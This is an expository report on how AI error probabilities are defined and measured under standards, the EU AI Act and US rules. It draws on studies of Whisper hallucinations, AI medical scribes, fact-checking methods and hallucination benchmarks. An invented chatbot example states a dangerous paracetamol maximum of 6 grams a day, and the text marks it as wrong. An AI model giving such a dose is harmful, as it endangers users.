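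A diagnostic aid that marks possible tumours on X-rays for a doctor does not fit the scheme, because it does not keep any equipment in a safe state. TR 5469 also deals only with protective functions, and offers no method for AI that makes people safer by informing them. Yet if the aid misses a tumour, the patient can be harmed. The doctor may still notice the tumour, but may also look less carefully at areas the aid left unmarked.

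ISO/IEC 5338, however, counts health care as related to safety, and its clause 6.3.4 refers developers of medical devices to ISO 14971, the risk management standard for such devices. The stronger duty in clause 6.3.7 therefore almost certainly covers the diagnostic aid, even though the aid has no safety function as IEC 61508 defines the term.

Whether measurement is required for a route planner depends on who or what follows the route. A bad suggestion to a human driver usually only causes a delay. In a self-driving car, the planner can affect safety at level C. Suppose the car's emergency braking fails in one of 10,000 encounters with a person in its path. On main roads, where such encounters occur once every 100 hours, the braking fails dangerously once per million hours. If the planner prefers short cuts through streets where they occur every 20 hours, the rate rises to five per million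 hours, although the braking has not changed. A test that counted only slow or impassable routes as errors would miss this effect.

A general chatbot has no safety function and no particular field of use, but a user may ask it whether two medicines are safe together, and a wrong answer could be fatal. The definition of safety in ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 is broad, but it refers to "defined conditions". Without that phrase, almost any software that gives advice could count as safety-related, and the two levels in clause 6.3.7 would lose their purpose. If a hospital offers the chatbot to patients for questions about their medicines, the conditions are defined and the system is safety-related in that use. The general product probably falls only under the recommendation.

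For clause 6.3.7, a workable test is whether an erroneous output in the stated use could plausibly lead to injury or serious damage. The test covers the diagnostic aid and the self-driving car's planner, but not the film recommender. The model that books hospital appointments is a borderline case, because most of its errors would waste time but one that postponed an urgent appointment could do harm.

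### The force of the functional safety documents

IEC 61508 is a full international standard with requirements, so a manufacturer can claim conformity and an assessor can check the claim. TR 5469 observes that mature functional safety standards do not yet deal with AI, and that some explicitly forbid it.

TR 5469, to which ISO/IEC 5338 refers readers for safety-critical AI, is a technical report and therefore informative. It describes risks and methods and gives advice, but it sets no requirements, so nobody can conform to it. It presents even its classification by usage level as an example.

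The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to add requirements. A technical specification can contain them, although it ranks below a full international standard. DIN lists Part 1 as the requirements and says engineers should use it with the applicable functional safety standards, so it will not replace IEC 61508. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance, and Part 3 contains examples. All three parts cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions.

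The TS 22440 series is still in draft. ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3* lists Part 3 as a committee draft, and *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* described TS 22440 as under development in October 2026. A manufacturer who wants to use a neural network in a safety function therefore has to combine the requirements of IEC 61508 with the advice in TR 5469, and convince an assessor that this is enough.

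ISO (2024) published ISO/PAS 8800 for carmakers as a publicly available specification, which can appear faster than a full standard. It has a clause on conformity, so a carmaker can claim to meet it. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that engineers first decide which parts of a system ISO 26262 still applies to and which need ISO/PAS 8800, then allocate AI-related safety requirements to the AI system. For functions with complex sensors, such as cameras or radar, they also apply ISO 21448.

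ISO/PAS 8800 may soon become a series. ISO/IEC/ITU's *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2026) lists proposals dated 10 February 2026 for Part 1, on definitions and concepts, and Part 2, on general requirements.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires testing of high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. A system is also high-risk if its use is listed in the Act, such as selecting job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness.

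The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it, before it goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. This is much stronger than clause 6.3.7 because the provider has to measure, and has to set the thresholds before seeing the results.

The Act does not set a threshold for passing, and Article 9 does not specify whether a threshold applies to the test result or to the true error probability. That difference can decide whether a system passes, as in the contract for the turbine blades.

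Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. Article 13 requires the instructions to also include known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy. If the detector that misses far more people by night than by day were a high-risk system, giving only its overall miss rate would hardly satisfy Article 13.

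*Recital 74* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), part of the Act's introductory text, mentions EU law on weighing and measuring instruments as a related field. That law sets maximum permissible errors for a shop's scales, but for AI systems the recital states only that the Commission should encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act, including its definition of "safety component". That term had caused much the same uncertainty as "related to safety" does in clause 6.3.7. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. The first condition resembles the safety function in IEC 61508, and the second is wider. AI that serves only non-safety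 aspects of user assistance, convenience or performance optimisation does not qualify.

The emergency-stop system is clearly a safety component, but the Act's testing rules will not apply to it directly because the amendment moved machinery into a group of products that the EU regulates mainly through laws specific to those products. The Commission has to add corresponding AI requirements to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

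The diagnostic aid is normally itself a medical device. If it needs a third-party assessment, it is high-risk under the Act, but the Commission can limit particular duties where medical device law gives equivalent protection. A route planner is a safety component if its failure would endanger people, but not if it only helps a driver save time. The general chatbot is high-risk only if its provider intends it for one of the listed uses.

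The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. A system whose type and model is already on the market by the relevant date stays exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A recruitment tool intended for private companies and first sold in November 2027 could therefore remain on sale for years without a declared accuracy level.

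One reason for the delay was a lack of standards. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard, a provider who follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. These standards are meant to supply the methods that Articles 9 and 15 leave open. In July 2026, the European Union still described their preparation as delayed. Without harmonised standards, providers have to choose and justify their own metrics and thresholds.

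For AI systems that are not high-risk, Article 95 relies on voluntary codes of conduct. The EU's AI Office and the member states must encourage these codes, under which providers can apply some or all of the high-risk requirements. The chatbot's provider could use such a code to commit to publishing an error rate, but the article does not require it to. The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models. Providers must evaluate the most capable ones for systemic risks, which is not the same as measuring how often their answers are wrong.

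### Rules and guidance in the United States

The United States has no comparable federal law for high-risk AI in general, but it has binding rules for particular products. When the FDA authorised the retinal-screening system IDx-DR in 2018, it created a new category, retinal diagnostic software devices. The rules for this category, in section 886.1100 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, also apply to later devices of the same type.

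Manufacturers must clinically test a device under the anticipated conditions of use and evaluate its sensitivity, specificity, positive predictive value (the share of positive results that are right) and negative predictive value (the share of negative results that are right). Each measure needs a confidence interval. If a test uses several samples from one patient, the analysis must not assume that they are independent without adequate justification. The labelling must summarise the device's performance, with confidence intervals.

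Predictive values depend on the conditions of use, including how common the disease is. In the IDx-DR trial, about 24% of participants had the disease, and 173 of the 238 people with a positive result had it, a positive predictive value of 73%. In a clinic where only 10% of patients have the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 48%, so more than half of the positive results would be wrong.

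This rule is far more specific than the AI Act about what to measure, but it also sets no minimum performance. The thresholds that IDx-DR had to exceed came from its trial plan. The FDA judges whether a device's measured performance is good enough for its intended use.

Outside such regulated products, the main federal guidance is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. The framework is voluntary, and *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* contrasts it with the EU's binding duties. The framework's four functions are govern, map, measure and manage (*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, 2026). Under "measure", an organisation selects metrics for its AI risks, starting with the most significant, and documents the risks that it will not or cannot measure.

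The last step resembles clause 5.4.3 of ISO/IEC 5338, but the framework allows for the possibility that some relevant risks may be impossible to measure. It also does not distinguish safety-related systems from others. A company can follow the framework without calculating any error probability, though a customer can make parts of it binding by contract.

| Instrument | Systems covered | What organisations must measure | Legal force |
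|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 5338, clause 6.3.7 | All AI systems, with a stronger duty for safety-related ones | No specific quantity; for safety-related systems, they must consider AI-specific measures such as error probability | Voluntary, unless a contract or law requires it |
| IEC 61508 | Electrical and electronic safety-related systems | Dangerous failures of hardware, against numerical targets; no failure rate for software | Voluntary, unless a contract or law requires it |
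| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in or around safety functions | Nothing | Informative |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 series | AI in or around safety functions | Not yet settled | In draft |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Whether the AI system meets the safety requirements allocated to it | Voluntary, unless a contract or law requires it |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 13 and 15 | High-risk AI systems, except those under separate product rules such as machinery | Performance against metrics and thresholds set in advance; accuracy, for the instructions | Law, applying from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
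| EU AI Act, Article 95 | Other AI systems | Whatever a code of conduct contains | Voluntary |
| US rule 21 CFR 886.1100 | Retinal diagnostic software | Sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, with confidence intervals | Law, in force |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | All AI systems | Metrics that the organisation selects | Voluntary |

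## The case for measuring errors in all AI systems

Clause 6.3.7 of ISO/IEC 5338 recommends AI-specific measures such as error probability even for systems unrelated to safety, but gives no reason. The argument has to be assembled from other clauses, other documents and evidence about AI systems in use. It has five premises:

1. Developers should expect a learned model to err at some rate.
2. Nobody can read that rate from the code.
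3. Errors cost someone something even where nobody can be injured.
4. A tool built for harmless purposes may end up in a safety-related use.
5. A basic measurement is cheap compared with the decisions it informs.

The first two come from ISO/IEC 5338, and the third comes from a proposal for another ISO/IEC document. The last two are inferences, supported mostly by evidence from speech transcription and medical record-keeping.

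### Expected errors and their costs

According to Clause 5.1 of the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, it is important for stakeholders to recognise that machine-learning systems do not always make correct decisions. For example, the buyer of a system that reads the amount due from scanned invoices should expect misreadings, because some invoices will be smudged or have an unfamiliar layout. The buyer can't find out how many misreadings there will be by inspecting the model's parameters.

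The first premise matters less if something else checks every output. Suppose a model proposes delivery timetables for a depot, and an ordinary program rejects any that assign a driver to two vans at once. The depot will never receive such a timetable, so how often the model makes this error affects only how long the depot waits for a valid one.

The third premise appears in ISO/IEC's *Information Technology -- Artificial Intelligence -- Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2024), a proposal for a technical specification. It lists business loss and information loss alongside human injury as results of failure, and calls reliability assessment important for all AI systems. However, the proposal concerns the chance that a system runs without failure for a given period, and excludes the factual correctness of outputs. *Ensuring AI’s trustworthiness*, a post on the policy site OECD.AI, defines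 failure more broadly, to include incorrect outputs.

If an AI invoice reader gets one amount in 200 wrong, a firm that pays 40,000 invoices a year will pay the wrong amount 200 times. Nobody is hurt, but the firm has to trace the payments or lose the money. The case for measuring errors is much weaker for a film recommender, where a bad suggestion wastes a few seconds of the viewer's time.

### From transcribing speech to writing medical notes

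Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, turns speech into text. People use it for subtitles and interviews, where errors are rarely dangerous. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested it on 13,140 recordings, each about one sentence long. The 437 speakers included people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

The researchers ran each recording through Whisper twice in April and May 2023. They looked for transcripts that differed between the runs and were longer than what the speaker had said, because invented text tends to change from run to run. They checked these transcripts by hand and confirmed that Whisper had invented text for 187 recordings, or 1.4%. In one case, a speaker retelling Cinderella broke off mid-sentence and Whisper added "Thank you for watching!"

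The two runs produced 312 transcripts with invented text. The researchers judged 38% of these harmful, or about one in 220 of all the transcripts. The harmful text included descriptions of violence, false details about names, relationships or illnesses, and imitations of an authority, such as a link to a website.

The 1.4% figure is probably too low for that version of Whisper, because the method missed invented text that Whisper produced identically both times. The figure also soon became outdated. In December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 of the 187 recordings still led to invented text.

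Koenecke and colleagues also warn that the usual measure, word error rate, can conceal the problem. A mistake that readers can easily correct, such as "orchestra violence" for "orchestra violins", can affect the rate about as much as a plausible invented sentence, which they have no way to recognise.

By October 2024, more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a medical tool that the company Nabla built on Whisper. Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, report that the tool had transcribed an estimated 7 million medical visits. (Schellmann also worked on the Whisper study.) OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in "high-risk domains".

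This supports the fourth premise, but one could object that Nabla and the hospitals should do the measuring, since they moved the tool into medicine. The objection has some merit because the earlier figure doesn't apply to medical visits. Nabla had adapted the model to medical language, and a visit lasts much longer than one sentence. If a 17-minute visit consisted of 100 ten-second segments, each with an independent 1% chance of containing invented text, 63% of visits would contain some. The actual share could be far lower if the errors cluster in a few visits with long silences.

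Knowledge of how the tool fails does carry over. Koenecke and colleagues found more invented text in recordings with longer pauses, so a hospital would know to test consultations with long pauses. It would also need the original audio, which Nabla's tool erased for what the company called data safety reasons. The fourth premise is therefore a better argument for investigating failures early and keeping the means to measure them than for relying on an old error rate.

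### Measurements of medical scribes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot in 2024 at the University of California, Davis. The 31 doctors who volunteered used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18% and invented information in 11.5%.

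In 19 drafts (5.3%), the doctors found an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it, such as a wrong dose or a false statement that the patient had diabetes. The 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 8%, and it would be somewhat wider if errors clustered by doctor.

The Canadian province of Ontario tested AI scribes before approving 20 vendors. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the vendors used their systems to write notes on the same two simulated consultations. Nine systems invented information, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and 17 missed key details about mental health in at least one consultation.

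Two consultations are far too few to estimate a system's error probability, but they revealed errors in the notes of every approved vendor. These results had little influence on the decision, because accuracy counted for 4% of the score, compared with 30% for a presence in Ontario. A vendor could score zero for accuracy and still be approved.

Doctors' own notes also contain errors, so hospitals need to compare AI scribes with human note-takers. Ashok Reddy and colleagues compared 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers on five simulated visits (HealthDay, 2026). The AI scribes' notes scored lower, especially for a visit about back pain, where they averaged 20.3 out of 50 and the human notes averaged 43.8 (The Hospitalist). Some of the recordings were difficult, with accented speech, background noise or masks (NEJM Clinician).

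*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports the opposite result for 18 outpatient appointments, with average scores of 37.1 out of 40 for the AI notes and 34.6 for the clinicians' notes. However, the AI notes scored slightly lower for accuracy and came out ahead mainly because they were more thorough and better organised, so a quality score can't replace an error probability.

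### When checking every output is worth the cost

Whether a measurement is worth its cost depends on what its result could change. Suppose a company uses AI to summarise 100,000 customer calls a year and is deciding whether a person should check every summary. Each check costs $2, and checking finds 80% of the erroneous summaries. Each erroneous summary that gets through costs the company $100 on average, for example because of a wrong refund.

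Let p be the error probability, d the share of errors that the checker finds, L the average loss from an error and r the cost of a check. Checking is worth paying for if

p · d · L > r, or p > r / (d · L).

Here the break-even point is 2 / (0.8 × 100), or 2.5%.

| Error probability | Errors found | Loss avoided | Cost of checking | Net result of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | $80,000 | $200,000 | −$120,000 |
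| 5% | 4,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 | +$200,000 |

Suppose the managers think the error probability is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. Without a test, their best choice is to check everything, which gains $40,000 on average. If they knew which it was, they would check only if it was 5%, and would gain $100,000 on average. Knowing the error probability is therefore worth $60,000.

A careful test of 400 summaries at $5 each costs $2,000. The managers would expect about 4 errors if the error probability were 1% and about 20 if it were 5%, so the test would rarely lead to the wrong decision. But the error probability could also lie between these values. If the test found 10 errors, the 95% interval would be about 1.2% to 4.5%. That range includes the break-even point, so the company might need a larger test.

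The company also has to find out what share of errors its checkers catch. If they caught only 40%, the break-even point would double to 5%. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* suggests that errors in AI-written notes may be harder to notice than those in notes written by clinicians.

For medical notes, the error probability hardly affects whether doctors should check drafts. Suppose reading a draft takes $5 of a doctor's time, and the doctor catches 80% of serious errors. At the 5.3% rate from the Davis pilot, reading every draft is worthwhile if a serious error costs more than about $120 on average. Even at a rate of 0.1%, the threshold is only $6,250, and harm from a wrong drug could easily cost more. A hospital can therefore require doctors to read every draft without first measuring the error probability, but it still needs measurements to choose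 between scribes or to notice that an update has made one worse.

Measuring errors can be quick if the people who know the right answer are already reading the output. The doctors in the Davis pilot took a median of 38 seconds to enter their ratings of a note, but most rated fewer than the 20 notes requested, despite reminders.

### Small developers and false precision

Small developers may not be able to justify the cost of even a basic test. The ISO/IEC proposal lists small firms among those that would benefit from reliability assessment, but doesn't estimate what it would cost them. In the customer-call example, knowing the error probability is worth 60 cents per summary, so a $2,000 test pays for itself only above about 3,300 summaries.

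This objection defeats the recommendation for a club that summarises 50 meetings a year, provided nobody relies on the summaries for anything important. Clause 6.3.8 of ISO/IEC 5338 supports such an exception because it calls for quality assurance appropriate to the system's use. The objection is weaker for a supplier that can spread the cost of a test among thousands of small customers.

Another objection is that a percentage can look more exact than it is. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of medical summarisation in which reported rates of invented content ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Rates can differ greatly even when everybody agrees on what an error is. For example, any text in the transcript of a recording without speech is invented. Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of such recordings in a 2025 test cited by *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space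 Projection* (2026). The figure was 86.9% for the recordings used in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026).

These differences limit what people can do with an error probability, but don't make it useless. Whoever publishes one should include the criterion for an error, the kind of inputs it was measured on and a confidence interval. A rough figure is enough if the whole interval lies on one side of the break-even point. The objection does defeat the recommendation where competent judges can't agree on any criterion, as with a system that writes birthday poems. Most free text is easier to judge than a birthday poem but harder than an invoice.

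### Unequal errors and pressure to improve the number

An average error rate can hide differences between groups. Whisper invented text for 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the other recordings. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes a test of two scribes on simulated consultations in which the interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe repeated 11 of them in its notes and the other repeated 12. Of the 10 mistakes in interpreting the patient's words, one scribe repeated 8 and the other repeated all 10. A hospital that tested its scribe only on consultations without an interpreter would not find these errors.

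This is an argument for measuring each group separately, though a small test can miss small differences. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1.7% and 1.2%, testers need roughly 9,000 recordings from each group. They need only about 100 per group to detect a difference between 10% and 1%, so even a small test can reveal the worst inequalities.

Once a number affects sales, developers also have a reason to improve the number instead of the system. In Ontario, vendors received the test recordings and produced the notes offline. They had to sign a statement that the notes were unedited, but the Auditor General of Ontario warned that they could have processed the recordings several times or altered the results. If a scribe made a serious error half the time on a given recording, a vendor who processed that recording five times would have a 97% chance of getting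 at least one note without one. The auditor recommended live demonstrations, which would make this much harder.

A developer can also improve one measure while making another worse. A scribe that writes shorter notes may invent less but omit more, so the Davis doctors rated both kinds of error. Whisper large-v3 invented text for 86.9% of recordings without speech, which Aparin and colleagues reduced to 27.3%. They also checked its word error rate on ordinary speech and found that it had become slightly worse. The risk of gaming limits how far buyers should trust a single number from a supplier, but it isn't a reason to skip testing.

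### Controls on use

Some people consider controls on how a system is used more important than its error rate. Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes* reports that Ontario officials responded to the audit by saying that doctors have to review the notes, and that there were no reports of patient harm linked to the roughly 5,000 doctors using scribes. Futurism's *Doctors' AI Systems Are Hallucinating Nonexistent Medical Issues During Appointments With Patients* reports that the responsible minister added that the errors had occurred in testing, not in use with patients.

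The officials are right to emphasise review, since it is worthwhile at almost any plausible error rate. But the absence of reports is weak evidence that review works, because an error the doctor overlooks may never be traced to the scribe. The approved systems did not require doctors to confirm that they had read a note. In the Davis pilot, doctors left 15% of drafts unedited, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the drafts were correct or the doctors had stopped reading carefully. To find out, a hospital has to measure how many errors remain after review.

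Other controls fail more visibly. OpenAI's warning about high-risk uses did not keep Whisper out of hospitals.

A control can make measurement unnecessary if it works regardless of how often the model is wrong. Clause 6.3.4 of ISO/IEC 5338 gives the example of an automated climate control system that should not allow heating to dangerous temperatures. If a separate device enforces that limit, protection against overheating depends mostly on the device's reliability and little on the model's error probability. The remaining errors make a room slightly too warm or too cold, and the occupants can correct them by hand. The recommendation to measure errors therefore doesn't hold for such a system, unless the wasted energy costs enough to justify a test.

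## Counting errors in open-ended outputs

Essays, programs and agents' sequences of actions are open-ended outputs, which have no fixed list of possible answers. Before testers can calculate an error probability for them, they have to decide what counts as one output and what makes it erroneous. An amount read from an invoice is either right or wrong, but an essay can contain one false statement among twenty true ones, leave out something important, or mislead readers without saying anything false.

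### One medical answer under four units

In an invented example, a man with a cold asks a chatbot how much paracetamol he can take. The chatbot answers, "Paracetamol relieves pain and lowers fever. An adult can take 1 gram at a time, at least four hours apart, up to 6 grams a day." The usual maximum is 4 grams a day, so the last claim is wrong and dangerous. The answer also omits that many cold remedies contain paracetamol, so a person who takes one along with paracetamol can exceed the limit without noticing.

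The man doubts the figure and asks again, and the chatbot corrects it to 4 grams. He then asks it to set reminders on his phone, and it sets four a day for 1 gram each.

| Unit | What testers judge | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The five factual claims in the first answer | 1 of 5 |
| Answer | Whether the first answer is free of false claims | 1 of 1 |
| Conversation | Whether the man ends up with the right limit | 0 of 1 |
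| Completed task | Whether the reminders stay within 4 grams a day | 0 of 1 |

The last two results could easily change. Testers might reasonably fail any conversation that contains a dangerous statement, because another user might not have asked again. The chatbot also never asked whether the man is taking a cold remedy that contains paracetamol, and if he is, the reminders are wrong.

Padding lowers the error rate per claim. If the chatbot had added 15 true statements about the history of paracetamol, the rate would have fallen from 20% to 5%, though the answer would have been just as dangerous. But the error rate per answer tends to rise with length. If 2% of claims are false and the errors are independent, an answer with five claims has a 10% chance of containing at least one false claim, and an answer with 27 claims has a 42% chance.

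For a safety decision, it is usually better to count errors by answer than by claim, because the person using the answer acts on it as a whole. Counting missed people is better than counting missed frames for the same reason. Developers who want to know what kinds of facts a model gets wrong will learn more from counting claims.

Neither count helps much with answers that are true but misleading. If a man with liver disease asks whether paracetamol is safe for him, a chatbot could reply that shops sell it without a prescription and that millions of people take it. Both claims are true, but together they suggest that he does not need to ask a doctor. Testers will record an error only if their criterion covers what a reader is likely to conclude.

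### Checking an answer claim by claim

Min and colleagues introduced a method called FActScore in 2023, which *ElementCheck* (2026) credits as the first to check long texts by their atomic claims, meaning statements of a single fact. Methods of this kind have four main steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with "paracetamol".
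3. Testers or a model set aside text that nobody can check, such as hypothetical examples. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that treating such text as factual claims can penalise a model unfairly.
4. A person or a model compares each remaining claim with sources and labels it.

The error rate depends on which labels from the fourth step count as errors. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) studies systems that look up documents in several stages before answering. A language model labels each claim as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, and only the first label counts as support. If an answer has 15 supported claims, two irrelevant, two unverifiable and one non-factual, its error rate is 5% when testers count only the non-factual claim and 25% when they count all five unsupported claims. The higher figure depends partly on the documents,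 because a true claim is unverifiable if none of them mentions it.

Splitting answers into claims seems to work well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the answer it came from, and 13 others made no sense without their context. The researchers checked whether the claims matched the answers, not whether they were true.

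Even when a split is faithful, the error rate depends on how finely testers divide the answer. If they judge the paracetamol answer by sentence, one of two is wrong, or 50%, compared with 20% by claim. *ElementCheck* cites earlier findings that the size of the pieces affects the later checks. Its method looks for factual elements within each sentence instead of fully splitting the text, which is meant to make the results more stable and limit the amount of work needed for checking.

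A list of claims taken from an output, however long, includes only what the model wrote, so checking each claim doesn't detect omissions. For example, checking the five claims about paracetamol would not reveal that the warning about cold remedies is missing.

### Expert rubrics

To catch omissions, an expert can write a rubric, a list of criteria for judging answers to a particular question. A rubric for the paracetamol question might require the correct daily maximum, the interval between doses, the warning about cold remedies and advice to ask a doctor if the user has liver disease. The chatbot's first answer meets only the requirement about the interval between doses.

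Omissions can lower the scores of even recent models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about software. The newer model was more likely to leave out key facts, according to the company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

Testers then have to turn the criteria into a result for the whole answer. In the GDP.pdf test, models answer questions about long professional documents, and experts wrote 1,275 criteria for its 100 tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes two scores for this test. The mean pass rate is the average share of criteria that an answer meets, and the all-pass rate is the share of answers that meet every criterion.

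The error rate per answer can be much higher than the error rate per criterion. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the best model, GPT-6 Astra, had an all-pass rate of 33.2%, so about two thirds of its answers failed at least one criterion. Tasks had an average of nearly 13 criteria, so a model could have this all-pass rate while meeting each criterion 92% of the time, if its failures were independent. Whether its error rate is 8% or 67% would then depend on whether a mostly right answer is useful to the user.

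Rubrics have the opposite weakness to claim checking, because they cover only what the expert thought of. The judge in GDP.pdf receives the question, the answer and one criterion, but not the source document, so it cannot detect an invented figure that no criterion mentions. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test, combines the two methods by checking each piece of work against both the rubric and the source documents. It gives no credit for work that contains a material invention, even if the work meets every criterion.

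A longer answer also has more chances to meet a criterion. Artificial Analysis lists a length-adjusted score for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

Experts may disagree about the same piece of work. In GDPval, a test published by Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI in 2025, professionals compare two pieces of work on the same task, such as a legal brief or an engineering plan. Human experts agreed with each other about 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them about 66% of the time. Graders who chose by tossing a coin would agree half the time, so 71% is only moderate agreement. Experts probably agree more often about a single factual criterion than about which of two reports is better. But if they disagree about three outputs in ten, an error rate based on one expert's opinion depends partly on which expert was chosen.

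### Abstention and the denominator

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that a model which always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. The error rate of any system that can abstain is informative only alongside the share of questions it answers. Testers also have to decide whether to divide errors by all questions, by the questions answered, or by some other total.

Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test uses an unusual denominator. Models answer short factual questions on 42 topics without search tools. They are told to answer only if they are confident, and a grading model puts each response into one of four groups (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). One question asks for the heat content of coal coke in millions of BTU per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty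 counts as not attempted.

The test's "hallucination rate" is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

The denominator leaves out every correct answer. The rate is therefore the share of questions the model did not answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer, instead of a partial answer or none. To find the share of all questions that it got wrong, readers have to multiply:

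share of all questions wrong = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Unanswered questions count against accuracy here. Two invented models show the difference, assuming neither gives partial answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% of questions | 50% of questions |
| Hallucination rate | 59% | 11% |
| Wrong answers | 23.6% of questions | 5.5% of questions |
| No answer | 16.4% of questions | 44.5% of questions |
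| Share of given answers that are wrong | 28% | 10% |

Model A gets about four times as many questions wrong as Model B, but it also gets more right. A third model with Model A's hallucination rate that got 90% of questions right would get only 5.9% wrong, close to Model B. So the hallucination rate alone doesn't determine how often a user will receive a wrong answer.

The two quantities are easy to confuse. A newsletter article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, describes the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, and gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. These can't both be shares of all questions, because they add up to 142%. The correct denominator is the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, which was 46% of the total. The model was wrong on 88% of those, or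 about 40% of all questions.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes the current version of the test, whose net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The table combines results from that source and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Where the company gives only some of a model's figures, the others are calculated from them.

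| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon have the same net score, although Fable 5.1 gives wrong answers about ten times as often. In November 2026, the hallucination rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis ranked Astra second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. If that means Astra was at least as accurate as Fable 5.1, it answered at most about 19% of all questions wrongly, or a third of its hallucination rate.

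The net score also counts a wrong answer as doing as much harm as a right one does good. If a model has a probability q of being right, guessing adds q − (1 − q) to its score on average, which is a gain whenever q is above 50%. For a question about drug doses, a wrong answer might be nine times as bad as a right one is good, and the model should then answer only if q is above 90%. A model that never answered would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025.

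A model can become less willing to guess without learning many more facts. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. (Whether models know when they are likely to be wrong is a separate question.)

These percentages are for difficult questions. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, partly because the company removed those that had become too easy. The company warns that the two versions' scores are not comparable. A person who asks a chatbot easier questions, or lets it search the web, will probably see far fewer wrong answers.

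### Judge models and how to correct for their errors

Having experts grade thousands of free-text answers is slow and expensive, so testers often use a judge model, an AI model that classifies another model's output as acceptable or unacceptable. AA-Omniscience uses one, which Jackson and colleagues chose from several candidates because it agreed best with human grading.

A judge that makes mistakes biases the result, however many outputs it grades. If p is the true error probability, d the share of erroneous outputs that the judge catches and f the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags, the judge will on average flag a share

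r = p · d + (1 − p) · f.

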